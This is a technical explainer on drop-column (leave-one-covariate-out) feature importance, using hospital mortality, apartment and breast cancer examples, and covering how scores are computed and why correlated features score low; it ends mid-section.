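# Drop-column feature importance: retraining a predictive model without one input to see what that input adds

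## Background: predictive models and the question of which inputs matter

Drop-column importance scores each input of a predictive model by deleting it, retraining the model, and measuring how much worse the predictions become. If they become much worse, the deleted input contained predictive information that the model could not get from the remaining inputs. The method works on any predictive model, including black-box models, whose internal workings are too complex to read directly.

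In a typical example from hospital medicine, *The impact of feature combinations on machine learning models for in-hospital mortality* (Stenwig, Salvo Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates the risk of death for patients in American intensive care units, trained on the records of 73,210 adults. The model took 41 inputs for each patient, including age, admission diagnosis, vital signs such as heart rate and breathing rate, and blood tests such as creatinine and urea nitrogen, two waste products that build up when the kidneys fail. For each vital sign and blood test, the team used the most abnormal reading from the first 24 hours.

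A clinician who receives a risk estimate from such a model will soon ask which of the 41 inputs matter. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a similar model at a hospital in Kunshan, China, and in *Machine learning-based mortality prediction models for emergency department patients* they call interpretability "a critical requirement for clinical adoption". But no single ranked list of inputs serves every clinician, because they can mean different things by the question. One may want to check that the model isn't relying on an input that makes no sense, another to stop ordering a blood test that adds nothing, and a third to find out what to treat.

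### Training a model and grading it

Each input is a feature, which is one column of the data table. The creatinine feature, for example, is the column that holds one creatinine result per patient. Training fits a model to past cases whose outcomes the analyst already knows, such as former patients who died or went home. The training procedure is called the learner, and it produces the model. Stenwig and colleagues used a learner named XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions such as "is the patient over 70?"). The same learner produces a different model when it runs on a different table, and drop-column importance uses this by running the learner again on a table with one column removed.

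A model can fit chance patterns in its training data and then predict poorly for new patients. Analysts therefore test it on held-out data, meaning cases not used in training. Jiang and colleagues trained their models on 1,111 of their 1,389 patients and tested them on the other 278.

The grade can take several forms. A loss measures how wrong a prediction is, so lower is better. Under squared error, a model that gives a 0.9 risk of death to a patient who dies has a loss of 0.01 (the gap of 0.1, squared), while the same prediction for a patient who survives has a loss of 0.81. R-squared suits numerical outcomes, such as days in hospital, and is the share of the variation in the outcome that the model accounts for. If guessing the average stay for everyone gives a mean squared error of 10 and the model's predictions give 6, R-squared is 0.4.

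The usual performance measure for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Medical papers also call it the c-statistic, which *Application of clinical prediction modeling in pediatric neurosurgery* defines as the probability that the model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model with 41 inputs reached 0.855, so if we randomly paired a patient who died with one who survived, it would give the higher risk to the one who died about 85% of the time. APACHE IV, an established severity score that uses mostly the same variables, reached 0.841.

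AUROC depends only on the order of the risks, so halving every patient's estimate leaves it unchanged, although the estimates may now be badly wrong. It also varies from sample to sample. In Kunshan, the best model scored 0.96 on a test set of 278 held-out patients, about 32 of whom died. The same learning method averaged 0.91 over five different divisions of the data. An analyst interpreting a drop of 0.01 after deleting a column has to account for variation of that size.

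### Three meanings of "importance"

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) suggest that, before scoring a feature, analysts state what would make it irrelevant. For the hospital model, there are at least three ways to define irrelevance.

The clinician may be asking which inputs the trained model uses. In this sense, heart rate is irrelevant if changing it while every other input stays fixed never changes the prediction. This is a property of the model rather than of the patients, so another model trained on the same patients can behave differently. Jiang and colleagues listed importance scores for six of their models. Serum lactate, which rises when tissues run short of oxygen, scored 0.402 in gradient boosting and 0.121 in LightGBM, a closely related method. In AdaBoost it ranked second, behind base excess, a measure of the blood's acid balance. Software packages do not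 all compute these built-in scores in the same way, which may explain some of the variation. But Parr, Wilson and Hamrick (2020), in *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance*, criticize the fact that even a single method can give different importances for the same data set when applied through different models.

The question may also be what information the data hold about the outcome, regardless of which model is trained. The answer depends on which other inputs are already known. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers. The doctor could ask three separate questions about a biomarker: whether it is associated with the disease at all, whether the best possible prediction requires it given all the other biomarkers, and whether a chosen group of the others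 could replace it.

How well an input predicts by itself can understate or overstate what it adds to a model's other inputs. Suppose an outcome occurs exactly when two coin flips differ. Neither flip alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together predict it perfectly, so a model needs both. A near-exact copy of a useful blood test predicts well by itself but adds almost nothing to the original.

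Drop-column importance is meant to measure a feature's conditional importance, which is what the feature adds given all the others. Raskutti and colleagues define a version of conditional importance as the lowest average loss that a class of models can reach without the feature, minus the lowest it can reach with the feature. This difference can be zero for an informative feature if the class of models is too simple to use it, or if the loss doesn't reflect the kind of information it holds. For example, a model minimizes squared error by predicting the average, so a feature that identifies patients whose blood pressure will swing widely, without shifting the average pressure, scores zero.

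Finally, the clinician may want to know what causes the outcome, meaning what would change it if someone intervened. In the intensive-care model, being on a ventilator ranked second only to age, but taking patients off ventilators would not save them. They are on ventilators because they cannot breathe well enough alone, and the model uses that association. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) lists causal interpretation among its pitfalls because standard training picks up associations and does not model causes.

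Raskutti and colleagues prove that when a randomized experiment assigns a feature's values, the feature is associated with the outcome if and only if it affects the outcome. Nobody assigns age or creatinine at random, but people still conclude that such features affect the outcome, or at least look for such effects. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, observe that analysts use importance scores both to explain models and to pick out plausible causes in the data, and argue that no single framework can satisfy all the properties one would want of a score across its various uses.

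### Shuffling a column and dropping a column

Permutation importance scores a feature by shuffling its values among the held-out cases and measuring the trained model's error again, without retraining. For example, one patient's creatinine result is moved to another patient's row. The rise in error measures how much the model depended on having the correct values.

In *Random Forests* (2001), Leo Breiman introduced a way to measure how much each input matters to a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees. Each tree trains on a random sample of the cases, and the cases left out of that sample serve as its held-out data. Breiman shuffled one variable at a time in the held-out cases and recorded the percentage increase in misclassification. On a diabetes data set, shuffling variable 2 increased misclassification by far the most, followed by variable 8 and then variable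 6.

Breiman also checked the ranking by rerunning the forest on selected variables. The error was 23.1% with all the variables and 29.7% with variable 2 alone. Adding variable 8 to variable 2 reduced the error only to 29.4%, while adding the lower-ranked variable 6 instead reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to variable 8 carrying some of the same information as variable 2. The paper that introduced shuffling therefore already included a case where retraining put two features in a different order.

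Drop-column importance is the difference in performance between a full model, trained on all the features, and a reduced model, trained on all but one, when both are tested on the same held-out data. If the intensive-care model's AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.850 after retraining without the creatinine column, creatinine's importance would be 0.005. The retrained model can compensate for the missing feature by using the remaining ones, such as urea nitrogen, which also reflects kidney function.

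Authors disagree about what the drop-column score describes. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) treats it as a fact about one specific trained model, which it compares with a reduced version that lacks the feature. In Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance*, the interpretation shifts from the single model to the learner and how it reacts to losing a feature, because the comparison involves newly trained models. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) shows that, under squared error, the score converges to the feature's conditional importance in the population if the full and reduced models both converge to the best possible prediction functions.

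These positions differ less than they seem to. A drop-column score always compares two particular models trained with the same learning algorithm, one with the input and one without it. The closer that algorithm comes to the best possible predictions, the more we can learn about the data from the score. With few patients or a poor algorithm, we may learn very little. The procedure does not show whether an input causes the outcome.

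### Where the names come from

Long before random forests existed, statisticians measured what a predictor added by deleting it. They fitted a linear regression, fitted it again without that predictor, and compared the two values of R-squared. Darlington discussed the fall in R-squared in 1968 under the name "usefulness", and Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, points out that it ranks predictors in the same order as the t-tests on their coefficients.

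In an example from the teaching page *Measuring the Importance of Variables in Multiple Regression (2 of 3)*, high school grades, SAT scores and letters of recommendation together predict college grades with an R-squared of 0.3997. Without the SAT, R-squared falls to 0.3319, so the SAT's usefulness, the drop in R-squared when it is removed, is 0.068. Without the letters, R-squared is 0.3985, so their usefulness is only 0.0012. Yet the next page, *Measuring the Importance of Variables in Multiple Regression (3 of 3)*, gives the letters a correlation of 0.35 with college grades. As the only predictor, they would have an R-squared of about 0.12, the square of that correlation, which is about a hundred times their usefulness.

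Usefulness is calculated from R-squared on the same cases used to fit the model, where removing a predictor can never raise R-squared. Drop-column importance is calculated on held-out data, where a column of pure noise may make the predictions worse. Removing that column then improves them, so its score is negative.

The general version, for any learner, got its first well-known name, "leave-one-covariate-out" (LOCO), from a paper about prediction intervals. Covariate is a statistician's word for feature. Jing Lei, Max G'Sell, Alessandro Rinaldo, Ryan Tibshirani and Larry Wasserman, statisticians at Carnegie Mellon University, first circulated the paper in 2016. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017) set out LOCO in a revision, *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*. They wanted a measure of importance that was not tied to linear regression and would still make sense when the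 model is wrong, so they defined it as the extra prediction error after refitting without the covariate. They described it as similar in spirit to Breiman's measure. The journal version followed in 2018.

The term "drop-column importance" comes from an article published the same year. Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues (2018) wrote *Beware Default Random Forest Importances* for working data scientists who trusted the importance scores their software printed by default. They trained a random forest to predict how much interest New York apartment listings would attract, and included a column of random numbers among the inputs. The default score in scikit-learn, a Python library, ranked the random numbers above the number of bedrooms. Drop-column importance ranked them last, with a negative score. Parr and colleagues called the drop-column result a "ground truth" for importance, which is too strong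 unless the question is how well this particular learner predicts without the column.

Molnar calls the method LOFO, for "leave one feature out", but sometimes uses LOCO, the acronym from Lei and colleagues, who gave the first formal description that Molnar knows of. Statisticians usually call it LOCO. The software package *xplainfi* (2026) also uses that name, along with "leave-one-group-out" for deleting several features at once and "leave-one-covariate-in" for training on a single feature.

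All these names refer to the same basic procedure, but the scores are not always in the same units. Lei and colleagues took the difference in absolute error on each new case. Parr and colleagues used the fall in accuracy or R-squared. In his chapter, Molnar allows either the difference between the two errors or their ratio.

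## How the score is computed, step by step

An analyst can compute drop-column importance for any learner with a short loop of code. The algorithm in *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* comes to these steps:

1. Split the cases into training data and held-out data.
2. Train the full model on every feature and measure its performance on the held-out cases.
3. Delete one feature's column from both the training data and the held-out data.
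4. Run the same learner on the smaller table, which produces the reduced model.
5. Measure the reduced model's performance on the same held-out cases.
6. Subtract one result from the other to get the feature's importance.
7. Restore the column, and repeat steps 3 to 6 for each of the other features.
8. Sort the features from the highest importance to the lowest.

The intensive-care model with 41 features would need 42 trainings, one for the full model and one for each reduced model. The analyst also has to make several decisions that can change a feature's score.

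### Subtracting in the right order

With a loss, where lower is better, a feature's importance is the reduced model's loss minus the full model's loss. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) writes this as an average over the held-out cases:

importance of feature *j* = (1/*n*) × Σ [loss of the reduced model on case *i* − loss of the full model on case *i*]

Here *n* is the number of held-out cases, and Σ means summing their differences. The following example uses squared error and four invented patients, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0.

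| Patient | Outcome | Risk, full model | Risk, reduced model | Loss, full model | Loss, reduced model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | died | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | +0.21 |
| 2 | survived | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| 3 | survived | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 4 | died | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 0.075 | 0.115 | +0.04 |

The feature's importance is 0.04. Patient 2's prediction improved without the feature, but patient 1's got worse by more.

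Some analysts divide the losses instead. The ratio here is 0.115 / 0.075, or 1.53, so the loss is 53% higher without the feature. A feature whose removal leaves the loss unchanged scores 0 as a difference and 1 as a ratio. Within one model, both scores rank the features identically, because the full model's loss is the same for every feature. They can disagree across models. A rise in loss from 0.02 to 0.03 and a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 have the same difference, but the first ratio is 1.5 and the second is 1.05.

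AUROC reverses the order of subtraction because higher is better, so the importance is the full model's AUROC minus the reduced model's. An analyst who forgets to reverse it will put the most useful feature at the bottom of the list. AUROC compares pairs of patients, so it cannot be calculated for a single patient. The analyst has to calculate it for each model as a whole before subtracting.

Whether a feature appears important can depend on the performance measure. In the table, both models gave every patient who died a higher risk than every patient who survived, so both have an AUROC of 1. The feature's importance is therefore zero under AUROC, but 0.04 under squared error.

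### Choosing the held-out cases

The simplest choice is a single random split, which is the default for the R function in xplainfi's *Leave-One-Covariate-Out (LOCO)* (2026). For yes-or-no outcomes, the function also defaults to classification error, the share of cases the model puts in the wrong class. This measure changes in coarse steps on a small test set. The Kunshan hospital's test set had 278 patients, so one patient who changes class changes the error by about 0.0036. If the cutoff is 0.5, a patient whose predicted risk falls from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't change the error.

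Cross-validation tests the model on every case. The analyst splits the table into, say, five parts called folds, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each fold has been the test set once. The Python package described in PyPI's *Leave One Feature Out Importance* does this for the full table and each reduced table, then reports the average and spread of each feature's importance across the folds. The full and reduced models must use the same folds, or the difference between their scores will partly reflect which cases were easier to predict. With 41 features and five folds, the computer trains 210 models.

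The score also depends on how the analyst divides the cases. The package's documentation gives an example from a Microsoft competition to predict which computers malware would soon infect. The operating system version predicted infection well in the training data. But the example sorts the computers by time before dividing them, so the test folds contain versions absent from the training data, and the feature scores below zero. A random split would have put the same versions on both sides and hidden the problem. The same could happen in a hospital that changed its laboratory equipment between the training years and the test year.

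Random forests offer a shortcut called out-of-bag scoring, which uses the rows left out of each tree's random sample. The software draws this bootstrap sample with replacement until it has as many rows as the table, so some rows appear several times and about 37% never do. It then predicts each case using only the trees that did not train on it, about 37 in a forest of 100. Parr and colleagues computed their importances from this score, so they did not need held-out data. The shortcut works only for learners that train on bootstrap samples, and it assumes that rows are independent. If one patient has two admissions in the table, a tree may train on the first and be scored on the second, which can inflate the score.

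### Re-tuning the learner

Hyperparameters are settings the analyst chooses before training, such as the number of trees in a forest or how deep each tree can grow. Analysts usually tune them by trying many combinations and keeping the one that predicts best on cases outside the training data. For drop-column importance, the analyst must decide whether to tune once, for the full model, or again for every reduced model.

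*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* describes a simulation that tuned the model once on all the features and reused those settings for every reduced table, because a separate search for each would take too much computation. The paper acknowledges that settings chosen for the full model may not suit the reduced ones. When they don't, the reduced model performs worse than it could, and the dropped feature looks more important than it is.

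According to Molnar, keeping the settings fixed takes less computation and probably keeps the new models closer to the original one, while re-tuning gives better information about the features themselves, since less of the score comes from badly fitted models. The choice should depend on the purpose of the analysis. For example, analysts at a hospital that is thinking of no longer ordering a blood test should re-tune, because the hospital would rebuild its model properly without the test.

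### Fixing the random seed

Parr and colleagues trained two random forests on New York apartment listings, each with 100 trees. One predicted the rent from the number of bathrooms, the number of bedrooms, longitude, latitude and a column of random numbers. The other used the same columns plus the rent to classify listings as low, medium or high interest.

Training a forest involves chance, so two runs on the same table give slightly different forests. The random choices come from a sequence of numbers determined by a starting value, the random seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. Parr and colleagues used the seed 999 for the full model and every reduced model, reasoning that any change in performance should then come only from the missing column.

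The code of scikit-learn, the library they used, supports only part of this. A forest randomly draws the rows on which each tree trains and the columns that a tree may consider each time it splits a group of cases in two. scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.ensemble._forest* shows that the draw of rows depends only on the seed and the number of rows. Deleting a column changes neither, so the tenth tree in the full forest and the tenth in the reduced forest train on the same apartments and leave out the same ones.

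The tree-splitting code, available as Debian's *_splitter.pyx*, draws candidate columns at random from the table's columns. With one column fewer, the same seed can lead to different candidates. Once one split changes, the groups of cases below it change as well.

How much this matters depends on how many columns each split considers. By default in scikit-learn, a forest that predicts a number considers every column at each split, while a forest that predicts a category considers only the square root of the number of columns (R-bloggers, 2021). The rent forest therefore considered all its columns at every split, which left little for the seed to affect. According to scikit-learn's documentation page *RandomForestRegressor*, the order of the columns is still random in such a forest, which can determine which of several equally good splits is used.

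The number of candidate columns at each split was the square root of the number of columns, rounded down. The interest forest had six columns, so each split chose between two random candidates. Dropping a column left five, and each split still chose between two. Each remaining column's chance of being a candidate therefore rose from one in three to two in five, so the reduced forest differed from the full one by more than the missing column. In a table of 36 columns, dropping one would also change the number of candidates, from six to five.

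Fixing the seed still helps because it lets the analyst compare the two forests on the same rows. But it gives only one of the many pairs of forests the learner could have produced, and seed 999 may happen to make a particular column look more important than it is. *xplainfi* therefore recommends refitting several times when the learner uses randomness, and its function does 30 refits by default.

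### What a negative score means

The column of random numbers came last with a negative score in the rent forest too, as it had in the interest forest.

The other methods disagreed about the number of bathrooms. Scikit-learn's built-in importance also put the random column last in the rent forest, but ranked bathrooms as the strongest predictor of rent, ahead of location and bedrooms. Permutation importance ranked bathrooms below the other three real features. Parr and colleagues preferred the drop-column results partly because those results matched what they knew about housing. That check is reasonable for a familiar subject but much weaker when nobody knows the right order beforehand. The random column is better evidence because it cannot contain any information about rent.

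A negative score comes from the limits of the calculation. Either the learner fit a finite training set imperfectly, or the held-out sample was too small to measure a tiny difference. With unlimited data, an extra column could do no harm, because the best possible model would ignore it if it were useless. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* accordingly defines a feature's conditional importance in the population so that it is never negative.

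A useless column could make both forests less accurate. The rent forest grew its trees until they could separate single apartments. Near the bottom of a tree, only a few apartments remain in each group, and a column of random numbers can easily separate the cheap ones from the expensive ones by luck. The tree learns that split, which is worthless for new apartments. In the interest forest, the random column was also one of the two candidate features at about a third of the splits, leaving only one real feature to consider.

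However, a useless column does not always score below zero. In *Getting Better from Worse*, Mentch and Zhou (2020) added columns of noise to tables with 100 training cases and five real features. Their forests considered every column at each split, like the rent forest. When the real features were very weak predictors, each added batch of noise improved the predictions, and with about 25 noise columns the forest beat the best random forest trained on the original table. With somewhat stronger features, adding noise improved the predictions up to about 50 columns and then made them worse.

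Mentch and Zhou explain that noise columns take some of the places in the trees that real features would otherwise fill. This reduces the influence of weak features, and the forest follows chance patterns in the training data less closely. The effect resembles regularization, in which analysts deliberately restrain a model so that it predicts better on new cases.

A feature can get a positive drop-column score without containing any information about the outcome. Mentch and Zhou applied a formal test to groups of noise columns, which should have been classified as important about 5% of the time. When the signal was weak and the group was large, the test that dropped the columns classified them as important nearly 30% of the time. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) points out that this result is correct, because the model does predict better with the noise. It would be wrong to conclude that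 the columns are related to the outcome.

Parr and colleagues advise discarding any feature that scores below a random column. This is a useful rough screen, but the cutoff is not fixed, because the random column's own score can be above or below zero depending on the learner and the data.

Mentch and Zhou found that the false alarm rate returned to about 5% when they replaced the tested columns with random substitutes before retraining, instead of deleting them. This also means a forest draws its candidates from the same number of columns as before. Molnar mentions a similar variant that uses a shuffled copy of the feature, but notes that the random shuffle adds its own noise to the score.

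The column marking holidays had a negative score in Molnar's random forest for predicting bicycle rentals, and he takes this as a reason to remove it. Because each score assumes that all the other features are still in the model, he advises removing only one feature at a time and recomputing all the scores before deciding on the next.

### What counts as one feature

The intensive-care model used one number for each blood test, the most abnormal reading of the first day, but many hospital models use several. Suppose a model gets creatinine as five columns: the latest value, the lowest, the highest, the trend, and a flag for whether anyone measured it. If an analyst drops only the latest value and retrains, the other four columns stay in the model, so the score will probably be close to zero. That score measures only what the latest value adds to the other four. To learn what the test adds,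 the analyst has to drop all five columns together.

Other columns may also contain information from creatinine. Laboratories use it to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, and several severity scores include it. If the analyst filled in missing urea nitrogen results by predicting them from creatinine, the urea column contains some creatinine information too, and the analyst needs to fill the gaps again without using creatinine.

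The analyst also has to decide whether to drop the missing-value flag along with the test values. Doctors order tests for patients they worry about, so the fact that someone ordered a test can predict the outcome whatever the result was, which is called informative missingness. If the hospital wants to know what it would lose by never ordering the test, the analyst should drop both, because without the test there would be no orders to record. If it wants to know how much the result improves predictions beyond the fact that a doctor ordered the test, the analyst should keep the flag in both models.

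Deleting only the missing-value flag may change little, because the gaps in the value columns contain the same information. Forests in current versions of scikit-learn accept missing values, and training determines whether each split sends cases with a gap left or right. Such a forest can use the absence of a measurement as a predictor without any flag.

*xplainfi* and the Python package both accept a list of column groups and remove each group in one step. In one of the Python package's examples, a model predicts cognitive scores from brain scans, and a very large set of columns describing correlations in brain activity counts as a single feature. Parr and colleagues grouped longitude and latitude when they computed permutation importance, which makes sense because it takes both numbers to locate an apartment.

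### Retraining compared with blanking a column

A similar-looking procedure takes much less computation. The analyst keeps the trained full model, replaces one column in the held-out data with empty cells, zeros or the average value, and measures how much worse the predictions become. This is not drop-column importance, because the model is not retrained to predict without the feature.

A small calculation shows how far apart the results can be. Suppose an outcome equals creatinine plus urea nitrogen, plus unpredictable noise. Both tests are scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The full model learns to add the two.

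If the analyst sets creatinine to 0 for everyone, the model's prediction is just the urea value. Its errors now include all of creatinine, and the mean squared error rises by 1. If the analyst instead drops creatinine and retrains, the new model multiplies urea by 1.8, because a patient with high urea probably has high creatinine too. The mean squared error rises by only 0.36, which is the variance in creatinine that urea cannot predict.

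The result of blanking also depends on the replacement value. Living patients don't have a creatinine of zero, so the model's response to it can be arbitrary. If the cells are left empty and the column had no gaps during training, a scikit-learn forest sends every patient down whichever branch held more of the training cases. If the column did have gaps, the forest treats every patient as someone whose doctor did not order the test, and in many hospitals those patients are healthier.

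The distinction also applies to tabular foundation models, which predict from labelled example cases without a separate training run on them. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* computes drop-column importance for these models by removing the column from both the example cases and the cases to predict, since removing it only from the cases to predict would be blanking.

Blanking is useful for estimating how a model will perform if an input becomes unavailable and the model isn't retrained. For example, if the laboratory's creatinine analyzer breaks down and the hospital keeps using its existing model, the hospital needs to know how much accuracy the model loses with creatinine blanked. The blanked values should take the exact form in which the hospital's system records a missing result.

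## Why correlated features can all score near zero

Several overlapping features can all get low drop-column scores, even if each predicts the outcome well by itself, because a retrained model can make up for a deleted feature with the features that remain. A hospital could retrain its model without creatinine and see almost no change in accuracy, then restore creatinine, retrain without urea nitrogen, and again see almost no change. A model retrained without either test could still predict badly.

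Correlated features would still score low with more patients or a better learner, because the low scores follow from the definition of the quantity the method estimates.

### What the score estimates

To define that quantity, imagine unlimited data and a learner that always finds the best possible predictions. Under squared error, the best prediction for a patient is the average outcome of all patients with the same feature values. The population score of feature *j* is its conditional importance, which compares two such predictors:

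importance of *j* = error of the best predictor without *j* − error of the best predictor with all features

Here "error" is the mean squared error over the whole population. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) defines importance this way for many performance measures. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) points out that this makes importance a property of the population, not of a particular fitted algorithm. Two hospitals with different patients can therefore have different true scores for creatinine even if they use the same software.

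The population score is closely related to R-squared, which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the outcome's variance. The error is therefore the variance times (1 − R-squared), and subtracting one error from the other gives:

importance of *j* = variance of the outcome × (R-squared with *j* − R-squared without *j*)

The part in parentheses is Darlington's "usefulness", but for the best predictor of any form instead of a linear regression. If the number of days in hospital has a variance of 25 and R-squared falls by 0.01 when a feature is dropped, the feature's importance is 25 × 0.01 = 0.25.

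The score also equals the average squared gap between the full and reduced models' predictions. For any patient, the reduced model's error is the full model's error plus the gap between the two predictions. The full model's error is noise that no feature can predict, so it is unrelated to the gap, and the reduced model's average squared error is the full model's average squared error plus the average squared gap. Subtracting the full model's average squared error leaves the average squared gap. A feature therefore scores low whenever the best model without it would make nearly the same predictions.

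### The linear case

Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, and the weight (coefficient) of feature *j* is β. Feature *j* has two parts: the part that the other features predict, and a leftover part that they cannot. The full model multiplies the whole feature by β. The best reduced model has only the predictable part, which it also multiplies by β. The two predictions therefore differ by β times the leftover part, and the average squared gap is:

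importance of *j* = β² × variance of the part of *j* that the other features cannot predict

*Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) calls the first factor "intrinsic importance" and the second "feature correlation". If the feature is standardized (rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1), the second factor is 1 minus the R-squared from predicting the feature with all the others. In the earlier example, creatinine had a coefficient of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with urea, so the rise was 1 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.36.

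Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, study a variant that shuffles the column in the training data before refitting, instead of deleting it. They take the square root of the rise in error, which puts the score on the same scale as a coefficient. When all the features overlap equally, this score is approximately β × (1 − Δ), where β is the feature's coefficient and Δ runs from 0 for independent features to 1 for identical ones. They also show that a feature's t-statistic in a linear regression is proportional to this score, with the same constant for every feature. Both measures shrink as overlap grows because the feature has less variation that the other features don't share. The derivation is for linear regression, but in their simulations it was also a reasonable approximation for random forests.

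### Two kidney markers and a heart rate

Suppose a model predicts a numerical outcome Y from creatinine (C), urea nitrogen (U) and heart rate (H), all standardized. Creatinine and urea have a correlation of 0.9, and heart rate is independent of both. The outcome is

Y = 0.5C + 0.5U + 0.4H + noise with a variance of 0.89

Creatinine and urea each contribute 0.25 (0.5 squared) to the variance of Y, and their correlation adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Heart rate contributes 0.16 and the noise 0.89. The total is 2, of which the two kidney markers account for 0.95.

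The full model's error is the noise, 0.89, so its R-squared is 1 − 0.89/2 = 0.555. The best estimate of a patient's creatinine from the other two features is 0.9U, so the best model without creatinine is 0.5 × 0.9U + 0.5U + 0.4H, or 0.95U + 0.4H. Urea explains 0.81 of creatinine's variance (0.9 squared), leaving 0.19 unexplained. Dropping creatinine therefore raises the error by 0.5² × 0.19 = 0.0475, which is its score. Urea has the same score because the two markers have identical roles.

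Nothing in the table predicts heart rate, so all of its variance is left over, and its score is 0.16 × 1 = 0.16.

| Model | Best predictor | Error | R-squared | Score of the deleted feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three features | 0.5C + 0.5U + 0.4H | 0.89 | 0.555 | |
| Without creatinine | 0.95U + 0.4H | 0.9375 | 0.531 | 0.0475 |
| Without urea | 0.95C + 0.4H | 0.9375 | 0.531 | 0.0475 |
| Without heart rate | 0.5C + 0.5U | 1.05 | 0.475 | 0.16 |

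The R-squared form gives the same answers. For heart rate, 2 × (0.555 − 0.475) = 0.16.

Heart rate scores more than three times as high as either kidney marker, although its coefficient is smaller. Creatinine alone would predict 45% of the variance in Y, and heart rate alone only 8%. The kidney markers rank lower because each can replace the other. Retraining without creatinine raises urea's coefficient from 0.5 to 0.95. Bladen and colleagues call this "absorption", meaning that the remaining correlated features take over much of the deleted feature's coefficient.

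In the next table, the coefficients and the noise stay fixed, and only the correlation between creatinine and urea changes. That correlation alone determines which marker ranks first.

| Correlation of C and U | Score of each kidney marker | Variance of Y from both kidney markers | Score of heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.0475 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
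| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.16 |

As the correlation between the two kidney markers rises, kidney function accounts for more of the outcome's variance, but above a correlation of 0.6 both markers rank below heart rate. At a correlation of 1, kidney function accounts for more than six times as much variance as heart rate, yet both markers score zero.

The scores also don't add up to the variance the model explains. At a correlation of 0.9, the three features together explain 1.11 of the variance in Y, but their scores sum to 0.255. The remaining 0.855 is variance that either kidney marker could explain, so it counts toward neither score. Removing both markers together would reveal it, and *iLOCO* (2025) compares joint and separate removal to detect pairs of features that are important but correlated.

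Correlated features do not always score low, because the outcome may depend on the difference between them. Suppose Y = U − C plus noise. Doctors use a similar comparison, the ratio of urea to creatinine, to help tell dehydration from damage to the kidney itself. With a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a variance of only 0.2, and deleting creatinine loses 0.19 of it. The two markers overlap as much as before, but the useful information is now in the part they don't share. *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* states that strongly correlated features always get low scores, which is true of copies but not in general.

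### Duplicating a column on purpose

Parr and colleagues tested the extreme case on New York apartment data. Their random forest predicted rents with an R-squared of 0.85, and longitude had the highest drop-column score. They then duplicated the longitude column and computed the scores again. Both longitude columns scored about zero, because the forest could still use one when they deleted the other.

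Molnar trained a random forest to predict bicycle rentals from weather and calendar data. Temperature was one of the two most important features until he added an exact copy of it, after which both temperature columns scored almost zero. He warns against concluding that the new model doesn't rely on temperature. Deleting the copy would restore the original model, in which temperature scored near the top.

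In Molnar's third example, which had no artificially copied column, a forest predicted the sex of penguins from their body measurements and species. The scores suggested that he could safely remove either species or flipper length. He would still keep species. Males of one species can be the size of females of another, so the model has to tell the species apart. The species column probably scored low because the body measurements already show which species a penguin belongs to.

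Near copies of a column are common in hospital tables, though exact copies are rare. Hemoglobin and hematocrit both indicate how much of the blood is red cells, and hematocrit in percent is usually about three times hemoglobin in grams per deciliter. If a table includes both, each will probably score close to zero, even if the model predicts an outcome such as the need for a transfusion.

### A data set in which nothing appears important

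Parr and colleagues also used a well-known breast cancer data set, where the overlap occurs naturally. It has 569 tumors and 30 numerical features, which describe cell nuclei in biopsy images. The features are ten measurements, such as radius, texture and symmetry, each given as a mean, a standard error and a "worst" value. The outcome is whether the tumor is malignant.

A random forest classified about 95% of the tumors correctly, both on out-of-bag cases and on a separate test set. Since 357 of the 569 tumors are benign, calling every tumor benign would be right 63% of the time. The 30 features together raised accuracy by about 32 percentage points, but no feature appeared important when Parr and colleagues dropped them one at a time.

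They almost missed this because of how they drew their charts. Plotting software usually scales the bars to fit the largest one, so tiny scores can look like a clear ranking. This is why their first chart of permutation importance seemed to show a signal. They then changed their software so that the axis always extends to at least 0.15, which makes near-zero scores look small. On this data set, changing the predicted class of one tumor moves the accuracy by only 0.0018, so a feature could rank first by affecting the predictions for two or three tumors.

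The coarseness of accuracy probably contributed too, since a model this good likely scores most tumors far from the cutoff. But the main reason is probably the overlap between features, which Parr and colleagues measured.

### Predicting each feature from the others

A low drop-column score can mean that a feature is useless or that other features can replace it. To tell which, Parr and colleagues trained a separate random forest to predict each feature from all the others. They call each forest's R-squared the feature's dependence. It measures how much of the feature's variation the others can predict.

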